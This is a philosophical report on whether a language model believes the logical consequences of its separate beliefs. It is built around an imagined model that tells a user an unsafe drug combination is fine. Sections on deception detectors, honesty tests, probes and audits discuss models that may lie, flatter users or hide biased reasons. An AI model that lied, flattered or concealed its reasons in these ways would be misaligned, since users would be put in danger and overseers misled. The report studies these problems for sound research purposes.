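# Should a language model be said to believe what its separate beliefs jointly entail?

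## The question and what is needed to follow it

Philosophers have long debated whether someone who believes certain statements must also believe whatever follows from them, a requirement called closure. The same question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A model may affirm two statements when asked about each, yet deny a third that obviously follows from them.

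An example with imaginary medicines shows the difficulty. In one conversation, someone asks a model whether the painkiller Velarin contains the ingredient somatine, and it says yes. In another, someone asks about the heart medicine Ordex, and it says that nobody taking Ordex should take anything containing somatine. Then a user who takes Ordex asks about taking Velarin for a headache, and the model says that Velarin is fine with Ordex.

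The model's replies fit three descriptions of what it believed about taking the two together. Perhaps it lied. It had everything it needed to know that the combination was unsafe, so on this description it believed that and told the user the opposite. Perhaps it made an honest mistake, like a tired pharmacist who knows the ingredient and the warning but fails to connect them, and sincerely thinks the combination is fine. Or perhaps it had no settled belief about the combination, and produced a reassuring sentence because such sentences often follow similar questions. Choosing between these descriptions depends partly on facts missing from the replies, such as whether the model had connected the ingredient with the warning, and partly on what the word "believe" requires.

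The choice affects lie detection, honesty testing and the search for latent knowledge. A lie is, roughly, a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so anyone who builds a lie detector needs examples in which it is clear what the model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples, since a false statement may also be a mistake or the result of a prompt that changed the model's beliefs. If believing the two premises counts as believing the conclusion, the Velarin reply is labelled a lie in the detector's training data; otherwise it is labelled an error. Honesty tests compare a model's statements with its beliefs, so their designers have to decide whether a model that affirms the premises counts as believing the conclusion. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and may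 use but does not report. A technique that gets the model to warn the user might reveal something it believed all along, or might make it work out something new.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of today's leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

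Suppose a language model is given the input "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers one after another. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it. A small network then processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. A run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are called activations.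 The software then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts another pass, repeating this until the answer is complete.

A model can draw the facts in its answer from its weights or from its context. The weights store what the model learned in training, and they stay fixed while people use it. The context is the text of the current conversation, including any documents the user has pasted in and any instructions from the developer. The model might have Velarin's ingredients in its weights, from leaflets in the training data, and learn of the Ordex warning only from the context. A new conversation normally starts with the same weights and no memory of the old one, so the model no longer has its earlier answer about somatine when the Ordex user asks a question. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this division to locate beliefs. A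 person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a neural network, the counterpart of such a standing belief would lie in the weights, and the counterpart of an active judgment would lie in the activations.

When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If they are right, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

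Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a particular use. In one common form, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the weights towards answers like the highly rated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is one way a model could come to say that Velarin is fine.

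Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose a coffee bean. In the drug example, a model that answers at once has to combine the ingredient and the warning inside its layers. A model with a chain of thought can first write that Velarin contains somatine, and that sentence is then part of the context for every later pass. Chalmers notes, however, that the written steps often misstate the reasons for a model's answer and probably omit much else that goes on inside it.

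Researchers who do not want to rely on a model's own words can use a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. To build one for truth, they run many statements they know to be true or false through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe receives only the activations, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about. In the simplest picture, the activations for true statements form one cloud of points and those for false statements another, and the probe learns the direction from one to the other. Researchers can then run "Velarin is safe with Ordex" through the model and see which side its activations fall on.

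A probe can mistakenly pick up a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training statements. One check is to alter the activations and see how the behaviour changes. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes on its activations to read which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for a square from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited the altered board. This result is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network uses the information.

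### Entailment and belief

Statements entail another statement when it cannot be false if they are all true. In the drug example, let

- *p* be "Velarin contains somatine",
- *q* be "nobody taking Ordex should take anything containing somatine",
- *r* be "nobody taking Ordex should take Velarin".

The statements *p* and *q* together entail *r*, though neither does alone. This relation between the statements would hold even if nobody had ever thought of them. Closure adds a claim about believers. B(*p*) stands for "the model believes *p*". The first question is whether B(*p*) and B(*q*) together imply B(*p* and *q*), a single belief that both statements are true. The second is whether B(*p* and *q*) implies B(*r*).

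A believer can fail at either step. The pharmacist may have read the ingredient on a packet this morning and heard the warning in a lecture ten years ago, and never had both in mind. She then believes each premise but arguably not their conjunction. A colleague might have both in front of him and still miss what they imply for the customer. With a model, one could try to tell these cases apart by asking whether *p* and *q* are both true, then asking about the combination. But the first question puts the two premises side by side in the context, and so completes a step that the model may have failed to take for the Ordex user.

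Failing to believe *r* is also different from believing that *r* is false. The model in the example told the user that the combination was fine, which amounts to denying *r*. If closure holds and the model meant what it said, it believed both *r* and its negation. A defender of closure who calls the reply an honest mistake has to accept that contradiction, while someone who rejects closure can say that the model believed *p*, believed *q*, and had a false belief about the combination.

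It is also hard to accept every consequence as a belief. Chalmers observes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for any *q*, in the sense that it is disposed to judge "*p* or *q*" true. A complete list of its beliefs would then be infinite.

### Why attribute beliefs to a model at all

Accounts of belief differ. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like. This definition is too broad as it stands because, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, not every state that represents the world is a belief. A supposition made for the sake of argument, for example, also represents the world. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour.

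By that standard the newest evidence favours belief talk, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied three kinds of question: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. They took 500 cases of each kind and put 16 different requests to the model about every case. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From part of the answers they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they read as the model's credence, or degree of belief, and they used it to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision *a* the rule was

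logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*). The rule allows only one simple pattern, in which a higher credence makes the decision more likely. For highly capable models the predictions put answers in the right order in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. They did much worse for weak models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

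However, the experiment concerns one unknown at a time, so it does not test whether a model's credence in one statement combines with its credence in another, which is what the drug example depends on. Smolin and Wilder also found that belief can vary between runs of the same model. They had two models start reasoning about each case several times, producing several openings, and then asked repeatedly for a probability after each opening. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which opening the model was continuing. So when the premises come from two conversations and the verdict from a third, it is fair to ask whether a single believer holds all of them.

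We also use beliefs to explain what a system does, and for that we need to know more than which concepts are active in it. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete statement is not enough, because a system that believes lenders often turn down a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

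Auditors have a similar interest. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations but actually relies on race or gender. To check those reasons, an auditor has to find out what the model really believes. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different kind of audit, in which the models mostly denied being sentient and classifiers trained to detect their underlying beliefs indicated that the denials were sincere.

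Sceptics reply that a text predictor believes nothing. In the best-known statement of this view, *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) wrote that a bare model has no real knowledge because it only predicts how a string of words will continue. He argued that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that, since training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about statistical relations between tokens. On that view, the model in the drug example has no beliefs about medicines to which closure could apply.

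Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system's training aims at with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced creatures that keep track of the truth in some areas, because doing so helped them reproduce. Keeping track of where cities are or what medicines contain may likewise help a model predict text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the compatible point that the company's models learn their own strategies during training, and that the developers cannot simply read these off. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply is sound, but it only removes one argument against saying that models have beliefs. We still have to find out whether a given model represents truth and uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for deciding this and are open to a negative answer.

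Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the reading of his position on which models are "just" predictors and so cannot have beliefs. His concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He says it applies most naturally to creatures that can go and look whether a pot is full of water and then change what they say. A simple chatbot cannot do that, but the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain cameras, tools and ways of acting. Many models now browse the web and run programs, so his caution applies less strongly to them than to the chatbots of 2022. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are at the opposite extreme from the sceptics. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that can know, believe and desire things.

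The question of closure requires only the assumption that describing models as believing things is useful, so we can ask it without settling this dispute. The rest of this report depends on that assumption. Anyone who finds "belief" too strong can substitute what Chalmers calls a generalised propositional attitude, a state that represents the world and helps to explain behaviour but doesn't imply that the system has a mind. The same question would remain: whether a model that represents Velarin as containing somatine, and somatine as off limits with Ordex, thereby represents Velarin as off limits with Ordex.

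## Closure principles, from full logical closure to obvious inference

The word "closure" covers requirements of very different strength. In the table below, B(*s*) means that the believer believes *s*. The last column applies each requirement to the model in the drug example, which affirms *p* (Velarin contains somatine) and *q* (nobody taking Ordex should take anything containing somatine) in separate conversations. The question is whether the model also believes *r*, that nobody taking Ordex should take Velarin.

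| Principle | Requirement | Drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Full closure | If the believer's beliefs together entail *s*, then B(*s*) | The model believes *r* |
| Single-premise closure | If B(*a*), and *a* by itself entails *s*, then B(*s*) | No verdict, unless the model believes the one statement "*p* and *q*" |
| Closure over several premises | If B(*a*) and B(*b*), then B(*a* and *b*) | The model believes "*p* and *q*"; no verdict yet on *r* |
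| Closure under accepted implication | If B(*a*) and B(if *a* then *s*), then B(*s*) | The model believes *r* if it also accepts "if *p*, then *r*" |
| Closure under obvious inference | If the believer believes some premises, and the step from them to *s* is obvious, then B(*s*) | The model believes *r* if the step is obvious |

Full closure combines closure over several premises with single-premise closure, so a critic can object to either. The lottery and preface puzzles, which concern uncertain beliefs, are objections to joining the premises. Full closure also counts every logical truth, such as "Velarin contains somatine or it doesn't", as believed, because any statement entails every logical truth.

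Closure under accepted implication covers only conclusions whose link to the premises the believer already accepts. In the drug example, that link is "if Velarin contains somatine, then nobody taking Ordex should take Velarin". This is an instance of the general warning *q*, but a model could affirm *q* without ever having applied it to Velarin. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether a model that has failed to make that connection believes the conclusion.

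Consistency, unlike closure, requires only that the model not reject *r* while believing *p* and *q*. A model with no view about the combination is consistent but violates full closure. A model that sincerely tells the user that Velarin is fine with Ordex is inconsistent, whether or not any closure principle is true. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, distinguishes explicit inconsistencies, such as believing a statement and its negation, from tacit ones, which become apparent only after an inference. He argues that believers have to remove some of their inconsistencies but that nobody removes them all, partly because people recall different beliefs in different situations. So a tacit inconsistency doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about medicines.

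### What "must believe" means

The claim that a model which believes *p* and *q* must believe *r* can be read in three ways. On the constitutive reading, believing *p* and *q* makes it true that the model believes *r*, without any further change inside it. On the normative reading, the model ought to believe *r*. On the evidential reading, the model's beliefs in *p* and *q* are evidence that it believes *r*, and this evidence is stronger the more reliably models of that kind draw that kind of inference.

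The readings are easy to confuse. A user who sees that *r* obviously follows may feel that the model must have known it, when the user has shown only that the model should have known it. The constitutive and normative readings are also hard to combine, because a norm has a point only if believers can break it, and on the constitutive reading nobody can break this one.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* shaped the formal study of both, gave closure a normative reading. Cherniak reports that Hintikka considered it "indefensible" to believe a statement but not its consequence. On knowledge, Hintikka claimed that a person who pursued the consequences of what they know far enough would come to know them, whether or not anyone does.

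Full closure is wrong even as a norm. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from *a* and "if *a* then *b*" to *b*, has no exceptions as a principle of logic. But Harman (1984) points out that the corresponding rule for changing one's mind does, because sometimes the right response is to give up a premise. If the Ordex user had mentioned that the manufacturer had taken somatine out of Velarin, the model should have dropped *p*, and its reassuring reply would have been correct. A more plausible norm forbids only believing *p* and *q* while rejecting *r*, and leaves open which of the three attitudes to change. Principles that link entailment to what one ought to believe are called bridge principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Normative Status of Logic*).

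Harman's other objection is that a mind that stored every trivial consequence of its beliefs would fill up with clutter, including the endless "or" statements that Chalmers mentions, such as "Velarin contains somatine or Rome is in Italy". But Harman adds that clutter is a problem only for explicit beliefs, the ones a believer stores, since implicit beliefs take up no room. His objection therefore refutes the claim that we have a duty to work out and store all the consequences of our beliefs, but not the constitutive claim that we implicitly believe those consequences.

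Cherniak's norm is narrower than Hintikka's. It says that a person ought to make an inference if it is sound, feasible for that person, and useful in that person's own view. Most sound inferences fail the last test, and Cherniak thinks it is rational to ignore them. Some philosophers would still keep the full requirement for an ideally rational person, but Dogramaci argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that this is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational". If the inference to *r* is feasible for the model, it passes all of Cherniak's tests, since it is useful when a user is about to act on the answer. We can then say that the model ought to have believed *r* and that its reply was negligent, which is a different charge from lying.

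### Logical omniscience

The constitutive reading of full closure has a respectable source. It follows from the standard formal account of belief, which goes back to Hintikka's book. A possible world, in this account, is a complete way that things might be, and it obeys the laws of logic. Some worlds are compatible with everything a believer believes. To believe a statement is for it to be true in all of those worlds. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, show how closure follows, and with two premises their derivation runs like this:

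1. The model believes *p*, so *p* is true in every world compatible with its beliefs.
2. The model believes *q*, so *q* is true in every one of those worlds too.
3. Each of those worlds therefore makes both *p* and *q* true.
4. Since *p* and *q* entail *r*, and possible worlds obey logic, *r* is true in any world where both hold.
5. So *r* is true in every world compatible with the model's beliefs, and that is all it takes to believe *r*.

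The three statements in the drug example can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Logic rules out the one in which *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false, leaving seven. Believing *p* and *q* rules out six more, leaving only the combination in which *p*, *q* and *r* are all true.

The derivation does not depend on how hard it is to get from the premises to the conclusion. Every step still holds if we replace *r* with a theorem whose proof fills a thousand pages. Logical truths hold in all possible worlds, so the believer counts as believing them even without any premises. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience.

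No finite reasoner is logically omniscient. Cherniak notes that a belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too complex for anyone to state in a lifetime, let alone understand. Even a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would face the same limits. So does a language model, which has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. Cherniak gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. He knew of people who had wanted all their lives to find out whether it followed from the axioms of arithmetic. If it does, full closure implies that these people either believed the conjecture all along or did not accept the axioms, and both conclusions are equally odd.

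In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989, first published in 1975), Hintikka agreed that omniscience is "obviously mistaken" as an assumption about real people. Cherniak argues that it is not a harmless idealisation like the frictionless surfaces of physics, because an omniscient creature would find most of mathematics trivial and ordinary people don't come close to that. He compares it to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning things released.

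### How obvious steps add up to full closure

It may seem that none of this matters for the drug example. The step to *r* is easy, so we could give up full closure and keep closure under obvious inference. Unfortunately, the weaker principle implies the stronger one. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, and Bjerring and Skipper both present the argument, which has three premises:

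1. The believer believes certain statements, for instance the axioms of arithmetic.
2. The believer believes every obvious consequence of whatever it believes.
3. Any statement that the axioms entail can be reached from them by a chain of obvious steps.

By the second premise, the believer believes the first line of the proof after the axioms. Since it now believes that line, by the same premise it also believes the next, and so on down to the theorem, however long the proof is. The believer therefore believes everything its beliefs entail, which is full closure.

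The third premise is hard to deny. Simple rules, such as modus ponens and the rule that two statements entail their conjunction, are together enough to prove everything that follows in standard logic. Each rule is about as obvious as an inference can be, and Jago suggests that grasping it is part of understanding words like "and" and "if". The argument doesn't rely on possible worlds, so it applies to any account of belief that accepts the second premise. We therefore have to reject that premise, at least as a claim without exceptions.

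The argument refutes the constitutive reading, on which each newly attributed belief can immediately serve as a premise for the next, but not the evidential reading. Suppose a model that believes one line of a proof has a 99 percent chance of believing the next. The chance that its belief carries through a hundred steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and through five hundred steps it is under 1 percent. Belief in the premises is then good evidence that the model believes nearby conclusions but very weak evidence that it believes remote ones. On the normative reading, a believer has a duty to believe the next line only once it has accepted the current one, so it need not have all the duties at once. But a believer with no unmet duties would still have to be logically omniscient.

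### Impossible worlds

Another response, which Hintikka himself proposed in 1975, keeps the worlds but drops the requirement that they obey logic. Someone unsure whether a theorem follows from the axioms treats two situations as open, one in which the theorem holds and one in which it fails. If the theorem does follow, the second situation is impossible, though it looks possible to that person. Including such worlds in the model blocks the fourth step of the derivation of omniscience.

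The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to admit. If every set of statements counts as a world, there is one in which *p* and *q* are true and *r* isn't, so a believer can miss the conclusion. But there is also a world in which Velarin both contains and doesn't contain somatine, and the account no longer guarantees that a believer draws any inference at all. Alternatively, impossible worlds might obey some weaker logic. Bjerring and Skipper object that believers would then be omniscient in the weaker logic, which is no more realistic. A weaker logic would also misdescribe a computer program that follows the ordinary rules of logic but runs out of time.

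What we would like is a space of worlds with hidden contradictions and no glaring ones. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about "subtly impossible" situations but didn't understand how to separate them from the blatant kind. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proved that under one natural assumption there is no separating them. He counts a world as blatantly impossible if at most one application of a rule to the statements true in it yields a contradiction. His theorem is that no space of worlds meets all of these conditions:

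- it contains impossible worlds;
- every world in it is complete, so that for each statement either it or its negation is true there;
- none of its worlds is blatantly impossible.

The proof uses only "not" and "if", which can define "and" and "or". A complete set of statements is consistent if it contains exactly one of *A* and "not *A*" for every *A*, and contains "if *A* then *B*" exactly when it lacks *A* or contains *B*. A complete impossible world must therefore break one of these conditions. If it breaks the first, it contains both *A* and "not *A*", which is an outright contradiction. If it breaks the second, it may contain *A*, "if *A* then *B*" and "not *B*", and one use of modus ponens gives a contradiction. Otherwise, it contains the denial of "if *A* then *B*" along with "not *A*" or *B*. That denial yields both *A* and "not *B*" in one step, which also gives a contradiction.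 Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible.

The drug example shows why this happens, although it needs a rule that Bjerring's proof doesn't cover, for applying a general statement to a particular case. Getting from *p* and *q* to *r* takes two steps: applying *q* to Velarin to get "if *p*, then *r*", and then using modus ponens. Suppose *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false in a complete world. "If *p*, then *r*" must also be true or false there. If it is true, it contradicts *p* and the falsity of *r* in one step. If it is false, it contradicts *q* in one step. In general, every line of a proof is true or false in a complete world, so the first false line contradicts the earlier lines it follows from in one step.

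The remaining option is to allow partial worlds, which leave some statements unsettled. A world can then make *p* and *q* true without settling *r*. Bjerring regards this as the most promising approach, but he doubts that worlds can leave just any statement unsettled. Even a modest reasoner should reject a world that contains "*A* and *B*" but leaves *A* unsettled. We would need a rule for what a world may leave unsettled, and that rule would have to make the same distinction between easy and hard inferences that the worlds were supposed to explain.

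Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, treat the content of a sentence as its truth conditions together with its topic. This gives a reason why someone can believe that Velarin contains somatine without believing that either it contains somatine or Rome is in Italy, since Rome is a new topic. It doesn't help with the Ordex user, because *p* and *q* already mention everything *r* is about.

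### Where the chain can stop

The simplest repair is to credit a believer only with what follows from its beliefs in at most *n* steps. In the drug example, *r* takes two steps by the count above, so the model believes it if *n* is two and need not if *n* is one. But the bound does nothing if we restart the count from each new belief. Bjerring describes an agent who always knows what she can infer in one step from what she knows. He says that if she knows "(*A* and *B*) and *C*", she knows *C* but may fail to know *A*, which is two steps away. But "*A* and *B*" is one step away, so she knows that, and *A* is one step from there, so she knows *A* too. His example works only if we count from a fixed initial stock of beliefs.

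If the stock is fixed, the bound stops the collapse. But the agent will then count as believing some conclusion exactly *n* steps out, and not another that is one obvious step beyond it. The count also depends on which rules we treat as single steps. Choosing *n* would be a reasonable way to model a particular reasoner, but it doesn't save the claim that a believer believes every obvious consequence of what it believes.

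Bjerring and Skipper give up that thought and put another in its place. They write ⟨*n*⟩B(*s*) for "the believer believes *s* after some *n* steps of reasoning". Their principle is that if some premises yield *s* within *n* steps, then

B(premise 1), …, B(premise *k*) together imply ⟨*n*⟩B(*s*).

The conclusion concerns what the believer can come to believe. If she uses it as a premise, the steps she took to reach it still count. If an agent believes *a* after one step and "if *a* then *b*" after two, she believes *b* after four, because modus ponens adds one more. An agent who can take only a few steps can't complete a long proof, even though she could take any single step in it. Bjerring and Skipper count an agent as logically competent if she can immediately answer "yes" when asked about a trivial consequence of her beliefs. On their account, the question prompts her to make the inference,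 and she acquires the belief as she answers.

The dynamic account fits the pharmacist very well. She didn't believe the combination was dangerous while she was thinking about something else, but she would have believed it a moment after anyone prompted her. For the model, the account gives ⟨2⟩B(*r*), assuming the model can take both steps. Before the Ordex user's question, the model could have reached the belief but didn't have it. When the user asked, the model said Velarin was fine. Either it failed to take the steps and was mistaken, or it took them and lied by saying the opposite. I think the dynamic account is right to leave us to find out which happened between the question and the reply.

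Jago tries to keep more of the original intuition. He calls it an epistemic oversight when someone fails to know a trivial consequence of what she knows, and he accepts that every real person has some. But he argues that no particular oversight is ever a determinate fact, so we are never entitled to assert one. He compares this to the vagueness of words like "greedy". A party guest who takes three sweets from a box isn't greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. Likewise, a person's knowledge ends somewhere in a long proof, but we can't say at which line. Jago writes about knowledge but holds that nearly all of his argument also applies to belief.

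He supports this with a measure of triviality based on the size of the smallest proof. Inferring *A* from "*A* and *B*" counts as trivial from level 2 upwards, modus ponens from level 3, and inferring "not *A*" from "if *A* then *B*" and "not *B*" from level 5. His system avoids the collapse because, at any fixed level above the lowest, two trivial steps in a row do not always combine into a trivial one. He then proves that anyone who determinately knows some premises never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of them.

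Vagueness surely explains part of what makes the collapse puzzling. But Jago's view is too strong as a general ban on saying that someone missed an obvious consequence. If *r* follows trivially from *p* and *q*, nobody could ever rightly say that the model failed to believe *r*, or call this an honest mistake, even if both were true. Yet the pharmacist may tell us herself, a minute later, that she hadn't made the connection. Jago would answer that saying so treats her as irrational, but she was irrational in that one respect, and people often say such things about tired colleagues. His system also allows for believers who have no view on *r*, since the situations they consider possible can leave open whether *r* is true. But it doesn't allow for believers who sincerely reject *r*, because a situation in which *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false would contain too obvious a contradiction.

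As a further objection, Bjerring and Skipper imagine a simple artificial agent that believes exactly *p*₁, "if *p*₁ then *p*₂", "if *p*₂ then *p*₃" and so on, and that can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is *p*₂, which by stipulation it doesn't believe, so this looks like a perfectly determinate oversight. A defender of implicit belief could reply that the list should include *p*₂, since the agent would assent to it immediately, and Jago does treat sincere assent when asked as a good, though fallible, test of implicit belief. But Bjerring and Skipper also point out that if we ask a competent agent about each of her trivial consequences in turn, she will say yes every time. That gives us good grounds for attributing each belief to her, even though we know that she lacked at least one of them. The dynamic account explains this easily, because each question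 can create the belief it was meant to detect.

Cherniak questions the "every" in the collapse argument's second premise. He argues that we attribute beliefs in order to predict behaviour, and that two extreme views of belief make this impossible. If believing something required only a willingness to affirm it, a person could believe that rain will break the dam, that it is raining and that she lives below the dam, and still stay where she is, so we couldn't predict what she'd do from her beliefs. If believing required perfect inference, no human being would have any beliefs to predict from. So he holds that having beliefs requires making some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to the believer. A believer can miss any given inference, except perhaps for a core of very obvious ones.

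Failing to draw an inference matters more when the premises are active in memory together. In Cherniak's example, someone who is thinking both that her trumpet practice angers the landlord and that she is practising right now will nearly always see what follows. If she has never put the two together, the inference is much harder, and missing it matters much less. The Velarin model affirmed its premises in separate conversations, so its failure resembles the second case. If the user had pasted both leaflets into the chat and the model had still said the combination was fine, we'd have some reason to doubt that it had understood *p* and *q*.

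Cherniak's condition is vague and never settles whether the model believes a particular conclusion. If the model believes *p* and *q*, we can infer only that it must draw a fair number of inferences like the one to *r*. I think this is the right result for the constitutive reading. Rasmussen goes further and holds that we can't expect the knowledge of an agent with limited resources to obey any closure principle, except the trivial one that whoever knows a statement knows that statement. He agrees with Cherniak that such an agent can still reason competently. Someone who wants to keep full closure can apply it to rational commitment instead. Jago suggests that a person is rationally committed to everything her beliefs entail, even though she doesn't know it all. In this sense the model was committed to *r* as soon as it accepted *p* and *q*, whatever it believed about the combination.

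### Obvious to whom?

All of these proposals depend on some measure of how easy an inference is, and that measure differs between reasoners. Bjerring notes that a trained logician can see at a glance that a complicated statement is contradictory, while a first-year student can't. Bjerring and Skipper allow for this by letting us choose the set of rules and the number of steps to suit the agent. Dennett asked what could justify a standard of rationality short of perfection, and Cherniak answered that the psychology of the particular subject could, including what it finds hard and how its memory works. Jago, by contrast, intends his measure of triviality to be normative. It comes from the meanings of the logical words and doesn't describe anyone's psychology.

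To determine what a language model in fact believed, an interpreter should consider which inferences are obvious to the model. If she relies on what seems obvious to people, she may wrongly credit the model with *r* because she can see it herself, or overlook a conclusion that the model draws instantly and she doesn't. Cherniak's theory of which inferences are easy describes human beings, and he remarks that it is easy to imagine believers with a different kind of memory. A model that loses track of one conversation when the next begins is such a believer, if it has beliefs at all.

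To apply the model's own standard, we have to specify the elicitation condition, the setting in which we ask. A model may need to write out a chain of thought to connect Velarin with the Ordex warning, and miss the connection when it has to answer immediately, so the inference is obvious to it only in the first setting. We also have to distinguish the ability to draw an inference from the ability to bring its premises together. A model might get *r* right every time someone puts *p* and *q* side by side in its context, but rarely bring them together unprompted. This report calls an inference obvious if the believer would make it at once when considering the premises together, so *r* is obvious to this model. Closure under obvious inference doesn't depend on whether the model brought the premises together when the Ordex user asked.

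We should judge what a model ought to have believed by the standards of the job it is used for, because what is obvious to the model is too lenient a test. A pharmacist who routinely misses dangerous interactions can't excuse herself by saying that they aren't obvious to her, and a company that offers a model as a source of medical advice can't make that excuse for the model.

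## Why uncertainty limits closure over several premises

Uncertainty causes trouble for closure even when a believer works out everything its beliefs entail, because small doubts about several premises can add up to a serious doubt about the conclusion. A model that affirms *p* and *q* may be only fairly sure of each.

### Belief as credence above a threshold

According to the Lockean thesis, believing a statement means having a high enough credence in it. John Locke proposed the idea and Richard Foley developed it (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999, *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*). Nobody has settled what the threshold should be. The examples below mostly count a statement as believed when the believer's credence in it is at least 0.90.

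On this view, closure still holds for a single premise. If *a* entails *s*, then *s* is true whenever *a* is, so a believer whose credences obey the laws of probability is at least as confident of *s* as of *a*. Closure over several premises fails because a conjunction can be much less probable than any of its parts.

Henry Kyburg's lottery is an extreme example. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, so the credence that any given ticket will lose should be 0.999. Even with a threshold of 0.99, a Lockean believer therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. But she is certain that one will win. If her beliefs were closed under conjunction, she would also have to believe that every ticket will lose, which she gives a credence of zero.

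In David Makinson's preface case, an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some of them are probably wrong. Suppose a model gives 300 answers about medicines, is 99 percent sure of each, and treats the possible errors as independent. Its credence that all 300 are right should be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so it would be foolish to believe that it had made no mistakes, even though it believes each answer. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio note in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* (2021) that philosophers usually take the preface case to refute the Lockean thesis because they assume that rational people believe the conjunction of their beliefs. One can equally well keep the thesis and deny that rational people must believe that conjunction.

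### Adams's bound

The logician Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt a valid argument can pass on to its conclusion. The uncertainty of a statement, U(*s*), is the probability that it is false, or 1 − P(*s*). If some premises entail *s*, then

U(*s*) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise *k*).

The probability that a valid argument's conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of its premises' probabilities of being false, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof of this to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

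Two premises with a probability of 0.95 each have an uncertainty of 0.05, so the conclusion they entail has a probability of at least 0.90. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.50, and with twenty it is zero. If the threshold for belief is 0.90, an agent with a credence of 0.92 in each of two premises believes both, but its credence in the conclusion can coherently be as low as 0.84.

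If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities lowers the conclusion's probability to the worst-case bound. In the drug example, this happens when *p* and *q* are never both false and *r* is false whenever either of them is. The credence in *r* can also be much higher than the bound, for instance if Velarin has a second ingredient that might be dangerous with Ordex.

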